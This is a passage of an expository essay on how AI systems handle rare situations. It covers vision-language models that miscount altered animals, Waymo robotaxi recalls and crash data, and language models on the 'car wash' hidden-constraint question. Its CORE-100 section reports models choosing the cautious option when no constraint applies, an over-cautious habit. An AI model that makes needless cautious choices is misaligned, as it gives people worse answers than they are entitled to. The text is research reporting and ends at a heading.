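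All these pictures are artificial, and a model might treat a five-legged dog as a drawing error. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore used scenes that are rare but possible. In one, a boy has written the wrong answer to a sum, and the question asks what he wrote. The researchers first put each question to a model without the picture, to find out what that model expected, and discarded those it answered correctly. Of 24 models, GPT-5.5 did best with 70%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash (68%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (66%). The other 21 were open models from the InternVL, Qwen and LLaVA families. Even with the picture, GPT-5.5 repeated the answer it had given without it 26% of the time.

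Ma and colleagues' own figures suggest that larger models are better at this, although the researchers conclude that they are not. Within each family, the largest models kept their blind answers much less often than the smallest. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the rate fell from 52% to 30%.

A gap between people and models can also look wider than it is because the models are old. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 96% for people and 60% for the best model on ContraSense, a set of pictures of things like burning ice and purple lions. But the best model was GPT-4.1, from 2025, and the others were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four small open models.

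Scores can also be low because of how the questions were chosen. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 18% to 31% for six recent models, but its test includes only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed.

Newer models still make this mistake. The best score Alzahrani and colleagues recorded on their altered pictures was 64.6%, from Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower.

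### Whether the fifth leg gets through

The vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the picture, may not detect the extra leg. Or it may detect the leg, and the rest of the model may answer "four" anyway.

Vo and colleagues checked this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. Using only the output of the vision encoders, the probe got the number of legs right 95% of the time, so the leg was usually encoded. But a probe is trained on the exact question at issue, so it can extract information that the rest of the model has never learned to use.

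For each altered picture, Alzahrani and colleagues measured the model's attention to the counted parts just before it answered. In one Qwen model, those parts got 35% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, and in one Gemma model, 20% more. Large, clear legs might both attract attention and be easier to count, so the researchers also changed the attention directly.

The attention formula given earlier weights each word or image patch in proportion to exp(score), so adding log 3 to a score triples its exponential. If the legs have 10% of a head's attention, this boost changes the ratio of legs to everything else from 10:90 to 30:90, which gives the legs 25%. The researchers tried such boosts in 12 settings per model, some of which also blocked out the rest of the picture. Even with the best setting for each model, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by only 3.3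 points on average across 14 models.

Other changes had similar effects. Blurring everything except the counted parts added 4.3 points, as did a warning that some counts might be unrealistic. Switching on reasoning in four of the models added 3.8. Replacing a word like "parrot" in the question with "animal" made almost no difference, so the picture must be triggering the stock answer even without the name.

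Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the evidence is partly available and underused. Given the probe, that is probably right, but tripling the leg's weight produced only small gains, which shows that expectation outweighs the leg by more than a narrow margin.

### A wolf howling at the sun

In another study, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that the picture usually overrode expectation. They gave two models the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the". With no picture, one of them, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across more than 400 such cases, the usual word remained more probable than the word that fitted the picture only about a quarter of the time. The other model, Gemma 3 12B, behaved similarly.

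Ortu and colleagues traced which parts of the networks favoured each word. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers, and the total determines the next word. A small group of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) in the last layers made "sun" more likely. The blocks between the attention steps, where models appear to store much of their factual knowledge, made "moon" more likely. When the researchers strengthened the heads that favoured the usual word and weakened those that favoured the picture, LLaVA-NeXT chose the usual word 74% of the time. The opposite adjustment reduced this to 16%.

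The two results are compatible if the picture and stored knowledge each add to the scores of competing answers. Suppose the picture adds 5 to the score for "sun", and stored knowledge adds 3 to the score for "moon". Softmax then gives "sun" a probability of exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(3)), or 88%. For the dog, suppose the picture adds 4 to "five" and stored knowledge adds 6 to "four". "Five" then gets only 12%. If boosting attention to the legs raises the picture's contribution from 4 to 5, "five" rises to 27%, but the model still answers "four". The boost would change the answer only for pictures where the two scores were already close, which would explain why each of Alzahrani's repairs corrected so few.

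These numbers are invented, but the two kinds of picture plausibly differ in this way. Putting a sun in place of a moon swaps one object for another and changes the whole scene. A fifth leg is a small addition to an otherwise ordinary dog, and the number of legs is one of the most dependable facts about dogs. Ortu and colleagues also built their dataset from sentences that a model would complete differently once it had the picture, so the picture was likely to determine most of the completions.

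The wording of the question also affects whether a model answers from the image or from prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines cases in which a model, shown a blue strawberry, correctly gives either the colour of this strawberry or the usual colour of strawberries, depending on which it is asked for. When asked "How many legs does this animal have?", a model should answer from the picture of the dog, but it often answers from expectation instead.

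### Is it only bad counting?

Vision-language models are generally poor at counting, and a sceptic could say this explains most of the results. A model that cannot count will still answer "four" for an ordinary picture of a dog, so its perfect score on such pictures doesn't show that it counted the legs. When Lin and colleagues replaced their ordinary pictures with random noise, models still answered over 95% of one type of question correctly.

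Poor counting may explain some of these errors. In the *CounterCount* pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Models trained to count scored 36% on VLMBias, about twice the average of the five general models. The new mistakes that appeared after Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds also look like plain miscounting.

But the errors cluster on one number, which bad counting doesn't explain. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 93% of ordinary counting questions right but only 15% of altered ones, and that nearly all its errors gave the expected answer. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen models scored zero on the VLMBias animals but close to 100% on a version of the counting task without the misleading expectation. Training them to count the legs of simple drawn figures raised their scores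 on the altered animals to between 22% and 35% but helped much less with other altered objects, so they seem to have learned to override only one expectation.

The same thing happens with pictures that require no counting at all. Chen and colleagues included altered attributes, such as a blue banana, and altered relations, such as mice hunting a cat. The averages for their eight models on multiple-choice questions were:

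| What changed | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 88.5% | 62.1% | 26.4 points |
| Attributes | 93.9% | 65.1% | 28.8 points |
| Relations | 95.5% | 73.6% | 21.9 points |

Scores fall slightly more for attributes than for counts. Some questions in this set ask what is unusual about a picture even when the picture is normal, which makes the scores on normal pictures harder to interpret. Still, seeing that a banana is blue doesn't require counting. Counting probably makes the mistake more common because it leaves the model with weaker evidence against its expectation.

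### "How many legs?" and "What is odd here?"

A model can answer "five" without detecting anything odd. A program that counted legs perfectly and had no other information about dogs would get full marks on the VLMBias animals, but it would be useless for spotting anomalies because it would treat five legs and four legs alike. To detect the anomaly, a system has to register five legs, expect four, and compare the two numbers.

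The models expect four legs, and in most cases the encoder has registered the fifth, but they often seem to blend the expectation with the input. In the prediction-error formula from the last section, a prediction of 4, an input of 5 and a weight of 0.1 give an estimate of 4.1, which rounds to four. The same knowledge that makes a fifth leg odd therefore removes it from the answer. An anomaly detector should report the difference of 1 between prediction and input, but a system that outputs only the estimate discards it.

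People's expectations get in the way too, as they did with the misplaced hydrant, but people can usually report the oddity when asked. A warning helps the models much less. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what was visible, average accuracy reached just 54%. People scored about 98% with or without the warning.

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) collected 361 real photographs from Reddit, mostly of things that are slightly wrong or unsafe, and asked eight models to describe any anomalies. The models were GPT-4o, o1, a Claude model, Llama 3.2 90B, LLaVA-OneVision 72B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and two versions of InternVL2.5. GPT-4o did best, scoring 57 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed anomalies and false alarms. The false alarms were partly failures of common sense. For example, one model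 flagged the star beside a lift button as odd, although it commonly marks the ground floor.

When the researchers described the anomaly and asked why it was odd, the same models explained it correctly about 85% of the time. The gap between finding and explaining anomalies was widest when something that should have been in the photograph was missing. GPT-4o found only 28% of these anomalies but could explain 95% of them. The scores are from 2025, and companies have since replaced the models. A language model marked the answers, though it agreed with human markers about nine times in ten. The study also has no separate human score, because it counted only the anomalies that people had found.

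The models could explain why a missing object mattered once they were told about it, so they had the information that it should be there, but they did not apply it when they had to search the photograph themselves. Dennett's R1 similarly had the information that the bomb was on its wagon, but did not infer that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too. The models' failure can be read more generously, since being told about an anomaly is a large hint and people also benefit from hints. The radiologists, for example, found far more lesions once they knew what to look for.

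The networks contain information about the individual picture, but they seem to compare it unreliably with the general rule that dogs have four legs. In Gemma 3, the heads that favoured the picture concentrated their attention on the odd object. Critics who think that learned correlations are not enough would naturally say that these models strongly associate dogs with four legs but have no separate record of this particular dog, with each leg as a distinct part that can be checked against the rule. The probe and the wolf experiment count against the simplest version of that diagnosis.

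If so, weakening the expectations would be the wrong fix, and Ma and colleagues have some evidence for this. They took a small Qwen model that kept its blind answer in 43% of cases. An existing method that penalises expected answers reduced this to 32%, but the model's score on a difficult reasoning test dropped from 56% to 42%. When they instead trained the model on true sentences about rare exceptions to its most confident expectations, the rate fell to 35% and the reasoning score stayed at about 57%. They had kept the training sentences separate from the test scenes, so the improvement didn't come from memorised exceptions. The model did better after learning more about the world, although it still gave the expected answer instead of the one in the picture about a third of the time.

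## The robotaxi and the flooded road: rare situations in deployed vehicles

On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. SFist reports that the water swept it into a creek. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The defect, according to the report, was that the software might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping.

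Waymo's software registered the hazard, unlike the detector that missed the Marines' cardboard box, so at least part of the failure lay in what it did next. The case resembles that of the vision-language models that encoded a dog's fifth leg but still answered "four". To respond well, the software had to connect the water with the fact that deep water lifts a car until its tyres lose their grip.

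Perception may still have played a part, because deep water looks much like shallow water. The software may have detected a flood without being able to estimate its depth. Waymo left the form's entry for the cause blank. People also misjudge floodwater, sometimes fatally, so this is not a clear case of brittleness.

Slowing down may have been a deliberate compromise, because a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Some earlier Waymo cars had stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles, and SFist speculates that the later software overcompensated for this.

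### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup was angled partly into the next lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and struck it at low speed. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car struck the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had riders, and nobody was hurt.

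Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the software's wrong prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), adds that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were at a significant steering angle. The pickup faced backwards, so these were its front wheels.

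Waymo has not published what its software predicted, but the software may have expected the pickup to move out of the car's lane. A towed vehicle normally rolls along its own length, so one at an angle is usually moving back into line behind the truck. Suppose the pickup was angled at 15 degrees to the road, moving at 9 metres per second and sticking out 2 metres into the Waymo car's lane. If it had been rolling along its own length, it would have moved sideways at 9 × sin 15°, or 2.3 metres per second, and left the lane in under a second, so a car following it would have had little reason to brake.

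But if the pickup's wheels were turned 15 degrees from its body, they pointed straight down the road. The pickup would have kept its angle and continued to occupy 2 metres of the lane for as long as the truck drove straight. The expectation that it would swing back into line is a learned correlation, which holds for almost every towed vehicle but fails when the wheels that normally cause the swing are turned relative to the body.

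A driver who knew nothing about steering angles could still have noticed that the pickup wasn't moving over, and stayed back. Waymo's software either did not make this correction or made it too late. The second car repeated the mistake because it ran the same software, which had not been updated after the first collision. Sharing software across the cars also let Waymo repair the fault quickly, and the company had updated every car by 12 January 2024.

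### The later recalls

Waymo has filed at least seven more recalls since then. Each covered most or all of its driverless cars, so the rising numbers below mainly reflect the growth of the fleet. The figures come from Waymo's filings and, for November 2026, from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Recall | Cars | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup on tow at an angle | New software |
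| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole in an alley | New software and maps |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | New software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater without stopping | Limits based on weather and maps; final remedy in development |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software and operating changes |
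| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips; final remedy in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after a police signal to stop | New software |

Waymo's freeway failures recurred after a software repair. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and that the two causes might act separately or together. Waymo installed new software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in eleven more incidents in closed lanes. None caused a collision, but California's Department of Motor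 Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

The hand-signal failure comes closest to the logicians' original frame problem. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped on 8 May 2026 when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision. AutoSpies is not a strong source, but a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that something temporarily blocked the view of the officer. An order to stop remains in force until the officer changes it, even if traffic hides the officer. The law of inertia would have preserved the order automatically, but the car behaved as though it had lapsed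 once the officer was out of sight.

### One exception after another

The recalls closely resemble the endless requirements for McCarthy's rowing boat. A car may follow a vehicle on tow unless the towed vehicle's wheels are turned, and it may pull over in an alley unless there is a pole in the way. This is the qualification problem, and each recall adds a condition that nobody had thought to list. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, makes the same point about police directing traffic. The officer may be hidden, may not be a real officer, or may send the car onto a road it isn't allowed to use. Hogan expects "a million more what-ifs", which engineers will have to solve as they come.

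In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that had to hold together in the utility pole case: the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface; the software had given it a low "damage score"; it was in the car's intended path; and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. Probably no one would have written down that combination beforehand. As with the flood, the software had registered the object but misjudged how much it mattered.

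The analogy with adding exceptions to a logical axiom is weaker when the repair is learned. An exception covers only the cases its author describes, so a clause about chains does not cover gates. Waymo's software is largely learned from data, and retraining it on a few examples may change its behaviour in many similar cases. The recall over chains and gates offers some support for this. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo acknowledged 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, and stated that one software release had made collisions with the whole class much less likely. But Waymo gave no figures for the improvement, and the release was the last of several changes.

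A change to a learned system can also affect behavior that nobody meant to change. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing then calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. Police issued 12 citations before Waymo finished installing a fix in November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo announced the fix.

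When the colour axioms failed in the paint pot example, a programmer could trace the error to a particular line, but an engineer who changes a learned predictor may discover the side effect only when a car passes a school bus.

The remedies for floods and closed lanes avoid both difficulties by restricting the world in which the cars operate. Cars can be kept off certain roads in heavy rain without a model of how water behaves. The microworld programs relied on the same kind of restriction, although Waymo's restricted world still includes several large cities.

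### The crash record

A list of recalls gives a misleading picture of how safely the cars drive overall. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. According to Waymo, human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had three, a reduction of 95%. Its other comparisons include:

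| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo produced these figures itself, using methods published in peer-reviewed journals, and releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The comparison leaves out freeways, where many of the 2026 failures happened. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

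*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. They found 64, which was 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. There were 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute had to use Waymo's mileage and crash reports, since no other source exists.

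Companies' crash reports are imperfect data because they can obscure the self-driving car's role. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort written accounts of crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle in 26 of the crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven when reading the companies' accounts. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), which probably describes the hand-signal collision, shows how this can happen. Waymo wrote that the passenger car "made contact with" the Waymo car, and didn't mention that an officer had told the Waymo car to wait.

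Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in the share that injured someone. It can't explain Waymo's whole advantage, because crashes in which airbags fired were also 82% less frequent, and airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on city streets, though exactly how much safer is uncertain.

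### Safe on average, odd in particular

The crash record and the recalls are compatible because unusual situations contribute little to an average. Suppose that 99 of every 100 human crashes happen in ordinary conditions and one happens in a strange situation. Now suppose a machine has a tenth as many crashes as people in ordinary conditions but ten times as many in strange situations. It would have 9.9 ordinary crashes and 10 strange ones for every 100 human crashes, or about 80% fewer overall.

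The machine's advantage would shrink if it drove where strange situations were more common. If five of every 100 human crashes happened in such situations, it would have 59.5 crashes (9.5 + 50), making it only about 40% safer. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't infer from a good record on surface streets how the cars will perform on freeways or in floods. Quartz (2026) reports a similar caution from analysts, who note that the cars drive only on roads that have already been mapped.

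Many of the odd failures don't affect the crash rate, because the cars that passed school buses or drove into closed lanes hit nobody. This may be partly because the cars are good at avoiding people and objects even when they are somewhere they shouldn't be. Waymo made this argument about the school buses, pointing out that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people had kept working.

Jang's results also suggest why driverless cars do better in ordinary driving. Human drivers hit the vehicle in front about as often as they are hit from behind. In rear-end crashes serious enough to count, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. IIHS points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A machine can avoid crashes of that kind by watching the road constantly, even if it understands the road no better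 than a person does. The crash record is therefore little evidence of whether the cars have a good world model, although it does show that they can drive very well without a complete one.

Waymo argues that its cars could not have such a low crash rate if they were unable to handle challenging situations, because its fleet is large enough to encounter them regularly. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles, only about one such driver in 14 will ever encounter it, but a fleet that has driven 271 million miles will have encountered it about 27 times. Engineers can learn from each occasion and update every car.

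That is an advantage over people, but people often cope with a situation the first time. On 6 November 2026, California police slowed traffic on a freeway near San Francisco so that officers could clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that a Waymo car tried to get past the patrol cars until officers blocked it. Hogan remembers being confused by the same manoeuvre after moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind because an officer swerving across the road with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. This is only one driver's recollection, but probably few human drivers have needed 27 examples to learn to stay behind.

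### Simulating what the fleet has never met

Another way to prepare for rare events is to simulate them. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos and generates realistic, interactive 3D scenes. Waymo adapted it to generate the camera images and lidar (laser distance) readings that its cars would record. Engineers can change a scene by describing what they want in words, altering the road layout, or making the simulated car drive differently. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include encounters with a tornado and an elephant.

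This goes beyond replaying the company's own journeys, which rarely include events such as tornadoes. It also offers a possible answer to the qualification problem, because a network trained on thousands of varied floods may cope with one that nobody described. But engineers still have to think of asking for floods, and they are much less likely to ask for a pickup being towed backwards with its front wheels turned. The system is more likely to produce such a scene if engineers let it vary scenes at random and look for cases in which the car fails.

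The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* lists a flooded residential area among the scenes the system could produce. The article appeared about two months before the San Antonio incident, so being able to simulate a flood evidently wasn't enough to prevent the failure. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it had used such scenes to train or test the cars' response on faster roads, so the incident doesn't show that the method failed. The simulated water must also behave like real water. If the generated car always drives out the other side, training on the scene would teach the system that flooded roads are safe to cross. The accuracy of such models is disputed.

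### When every car asks for help

A simpler remedy would be for a car to stop and request instructions from a person whenever something seems unusual. Waymo's cars already send questions to remote staff in some situations. In December 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and Waymo cars stalled in traffic and in intersections, adding to gridlock in parts of the city. According to SFist, the company said the cars had all sent confirmation requests at once and overwhelmed the staff.

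Relying on people to help robotaxis works when unusual situations are spread out over time. Suppose that 1,000 cars each need a minute of help once an hour. If the requests are evenly spaced, about 17 people working without a break could answer them all. If a power cut means all 1,000 cars need help at once, the same 17 people need almost an hour to clear the queue, and the waiting cars block the way for others.

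The cars in San Francisco correctly detected the dead traffic signals as anomalies, but their caution caused problems because they couldn't settle on a safe response by themselves. Human drivers at a dead signal usually take turns without calling anyone first. A blocked intersection can delay ambulances as well as commuters, and a car that stops unexpectedly on a fast road creates a new hazard. A lower threshold for stopping would have kept the San Antonio car out of the creek, but it would also have made cars stop for puddles again.

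## The car wash question: unstated conditions in language models

When a self-driving car enters a flooded road, it is often unclear whether the software failed to detect the danger or failed to respond to it properly. A written question avoids this ambiguity because it involves no visual detection. In one that spread across social media in February 2026, the user wants to get a car washed at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive.

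Many chatbots recommended walking because the distance was short. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question contains a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that a plan must meet.

*洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026) reported in Taiwan on 13 February that ChatGPT had given a second reason for walking, that the car might get dirty on the way. Gemini told a user to drive and asked whether the alternative was to wash the car by telekinesis.

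### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich ran the largest early trial, reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 15 some of the time, and 33 were always wrong.

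The trial also showed that a right answer can come from irrelevant reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive", with the argument that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it produced the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

The survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". GPT-5 did about as well, with seven right out of ten. A fair number of people probably read the question and got it wrong. Some who chose "walk" may have tapped without reading, but random tapping is right half the time, so 57% of the participants would have had to tap at random to account for all the wrong answers.

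Wunderlich ran the trial for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, and the article recommends Opper's own tools as a remedy. Opper has published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

### The link to the frame problem

Commentators soon linked the question to the frame problem. *The car wash problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the models treated a question about car care as a request for advice to pedestrians.

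The car wash question is mainly an example of the relevance problem. The logical frame problem here is to show that the car stays at home when its owner walks away, and the law of inertia settles that. If a programmer had also written an axiom that a car wash can clean only cars that are there, a program using Reiter's method would get the right answer. But the question doesn't mention this condition, so a language model has to pick it out from everything it has learned about cars. Fodor thought computation could not explain this kind of selection, because anything a person believes may be relevant.

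Language models have also made mistakes that resemble the logicians' original problems. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 on puzzles in which blocks, crates or trucks move around according to stated rules. They sorted many of the errors under the three classical problems:

| Problem | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Frame problem | An object that the action did not affect changes, or an object that it did affect stays the same |
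| Ramification problem | Someone lifts one block off another, and the model doesn't register that the lower block is now clear |
| Qualification problem | The model overlooks that an action's conditions are met, or adds conditions of its own |

These puzzles only loosely match the qualification problem, because they state all their conditions and the models sometimes add others. Wu and Liu don't report how common each error was, and the models they used are now old.

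Their remedy was to have the model carry out one action at a time and write down the state of every object after each step. On puzzles about satellites, this raised GPT-4o's score for predicting the effects of actions from 79% to 100%. The method copies every unchanged fact forward, much as frame axioms did, and it works best when there are few facts to copy. In puzzles that began with a long list of connections between places, GPT-4o's score for tracking the whole state fell from 80% to 53%.

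### Walking two kilometres to a car wash

A single question can't show how a model reaches its answer. The team that built CORE-100, a 2026 test described below, began by varying the distance. They asked seven openly available models about trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each question they calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word as its final answer. A positive score favours walking. For the coffee shop, the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance, because the car has to make the trip however short it is.

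Instead, the two curves had similar shapes, with the car wash curve lower. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. Converting the logarithms back, walking was about 4,400 times as probable as driving for coffee, and 134 times as probable for the car wash. The need for the car made the ratio 33 times smaller, but the model still strongly favoured walking. The shortest tested distances at which each model favoured driving were:

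| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | never |

The team concluded that the unstated constraint shifts the decision but does not determine it. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at the shortest distance, and even its score varied with distance much as its score for the coffee shop did.

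These scores can differ from the advice a model would give, because the team read them immediately after the question, before the model could write out any reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's scores favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which the model would be unlikely to recommend in a real conversation. GPT-OSS-120B's scores favoured driving in all six wordings of the car wash question, but the model was right only once in ten attempts in Wunderlich's trial.

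Some other hidden constraints had more influence. When asked whether to carry a large purchase home, four of six models rejected the idea at every distance. Five of six never chose a cheaper business that could not provide the service, however much money it would save. So these models could let a hidden constraint decide the answer, but they usually gave too little weight to the need to bring the car.

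### Five hundred prompts

The same team then wrote 500 prompts, called HOB, and tried them on 14 models. In 142 of them, an attractive option such as the nearest or cheapest one conflicted with a hidden constraint. The average scores were:

| Hidden constraint | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop has to be open | 81.7% |
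| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |

Conditions of presence were the hardest, with scores from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One possible reason is that texts often mention obvious obstacles, such as a heavy sofa or a flat tyre, as reasons not to do something. In the car wash question, nothing is wrong with the car, and the problem becomes apparent only if the model works out where the car will be after its owner has walked away.

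Models also scored lower when the wording emphasised the attractive but wrong option. In 19 scenarios, the team varied only how strongly the prompt suggested the wrong answer, for example by describing the car wash as "literally 50 meters from my front door" or as about two miles away. The average score rose from 70% with the strongest wording to 84% with the weakest.

HOB also included 141 prompts without the constraint. In one, the user wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash, so walking is fine. The models did worse on these prompts, averaging 74% compared with 84% when the constraint applied. This suggested that they sometimes chose the cautious option whether or not there was a reason to. But the two versions differed by ten words on average, so other differences in wording might have changed the answer.

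### Selectivity and CORE-100

CORE-100 removes most of that uncertainty. It consists of 100 minimal pairs, and the two versions in each pair differ in length by no more than two words. In an invented example, someone wants to go across the road to have a car cleaned in one version and a coat cleaned in the other. The right answer is to drive in the first version and walk in the second.

Five people rated each version, and the team kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on each answer and the answers differed. Nobody rated both versions of the same pair in one round. The team then tested ten models in July 2026, asking each question seven times, and measured what they call selectivity:

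S = p(cautious choice when the constraint applies) − p(same choice when it does not)

The cautious choice is the one the constraint would require, such as driving to the car wash. A perfect model would make this choice whenever the constraint applied and never otherwise, so its selectivity would be 1. A model that always recommended driving would get every question about car washes right, but its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0.

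Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time the constraint applied, but also 18% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. Some of the results were:

| | Cautious choice when the constraint applies | Same choice when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
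| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Testing each scenario with and without the constraint helps distinguish models that recognize the constraint from those that are cautious in general. Llama 4 Scout usually gave the right answer in 80 of the 100 scenarios when the constraint applied. But in 39 of those 80 it usually gave the same answer when the constraint was absent, so almost half of its successes may have come from general caution. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the constraint applied, but ranked fourth on selectivity. GPT-4o mini behaved similarly to these models in the ProRAC puzzles, where it often added conditions that were not in the rules.

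Over-caution usually does little harm in these scenarios, since driving when you could have walked wastes only a little petrol. It may also be a reasonable response to an odd question, since raters found the versions without the constraint somewhat less natural, and a reader may answer the more sensible question they resemble. The human score is also slightly inflated, because the team selected the pairs using the same people's ratings. Even so, the best model matched people closely, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot apply unstated conditions selectively.

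The models still did worst on presence questions, the type that includes the car wash question. When the constraint applied, the ten models together answered 73% of presence questions correctly, compared with at least 92% of each other type. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right. On average, the models chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

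### Prompts that seem to fix it

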